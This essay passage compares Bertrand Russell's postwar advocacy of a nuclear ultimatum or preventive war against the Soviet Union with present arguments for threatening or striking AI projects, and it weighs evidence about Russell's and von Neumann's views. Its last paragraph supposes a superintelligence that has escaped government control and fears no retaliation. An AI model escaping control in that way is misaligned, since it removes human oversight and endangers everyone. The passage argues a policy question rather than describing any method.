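Russell's reasons resemble Yudkowsky's. In an Amsterdam lecture in October 1947, reported in a newspaper under the headline *Europe's Fate in New War*, he predicted that a war after Russia had stockpiled bombs would leave western Europe as little more than a site for military outposts. In another speech that year, he called it "highly probable" that the Soviet government would yield to an ultimatum. If it did not, he thought, a war soon might be short enough to avoid utter ruin.

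Within months, Russell lost the confidence that had made the ultimatum tolerable, but he kept supporting the policy. In March 1948, after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia, he recommended the threat but gave no opinion on whether it would succeed. In May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war", and still endorsed the threat. A coalition that expected its threat to work could likewise remain committed to it after the holdout refused.

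That November, speaking at Westminster School in London, he compared war before Russia had the bomb, war afterwards, and submission, and preferred the first if Soviet policy did not change. Perkins reads this as an answer to a hypothetical question. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, maintains that Russell did call for preventive war. Lackey had argued earlier that an ultimatum demanding the surrender of national sovereignty hardly differs from a call for war. Perkins's distinction is sound for the 1947 speeches, but it is hard to apply to Russell once he had stopped expecting the Soviets to comply.

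Russell's later accounts don't settle whether he had advocated preventive war. In 1953 he denied having supported a preventive atomic war. In a 1959 BBC interview quoted in The Spectator (1996), John Freeman asked whether he had advocated one, and Russell replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." He also said that you can't threaten unless you are prepared to have your bluff called. Many people at the time understood him to be calling for war. Bone records that the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 in November 1950 to condemn his recent statements on the desirability of a preventive war.

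The evidence about John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped design the atomic bomb and establish game theory, is thinner. Life magazine reported in February 1957, shortly after his death, that he was saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" This remark has none of Russell's conditions, and the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb by 1950. Von Neumann told a Senate committee in 1955 that he was violently anti-communist and more militaristic than most people, which fits the quotation but doesn't confirm it. He probably favoured a preventive attack, but Life reported the famous quotation at second hand, seven years later.

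The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the nuclear war that Russell feared has not happened. If the West had attacked, its leaders would probably have told the survivors that the attack had prevented something worse, and nobody could have proved them wrong.

The peace since then doesn't show that the fear was unreasonable. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, there would still have been a 46 per cent chance of getting through the 77 years from 1949 to 2026 without one. At 5 per cent a year, the chance would have been 2 per cent. The outcome is therefore strong evidence against the view that nuclear war was almost certain within a generation, but it doesn't show whether the world was safe or lucky, or whether Stalin would have given in to an ultimatum, since nobody issued one.

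Russell also misjudged the concrete risk. Even Perkins agrees with Lackey that Russell was wrong on the facts about whether the West could win a nuclear war in the mid-1940s. The United States had only about a dozen atomic bombs in 1947, too few to be sure of quickly defeating a country as large as the Soviet Union. People who distrust speculative estimates of AI risk should be equally suspicious of promises that a strike will stay limited.

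Bertrand Russell's worst mistake in his Westminster School speech was probably leaving out an option. He considered war sooner, war later and submission, but not a long armed standoff in which neither side attacked, which is what happened. Someone who sees only a choice between bombing a data centre and extinction may also be overlooking other outcomes. The holdout might fail to build a superintelligence, build a safe one, or change its mind after a frightening accident.

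But the standoff lasted partly because Soviet leaders wanted to live and believed that an attack would be suicidal. The same concern could restrain a government considering using a superintelligence as a weapon, but not a superintelligence that had escaped the government's control and had no reason to fear retaliation.
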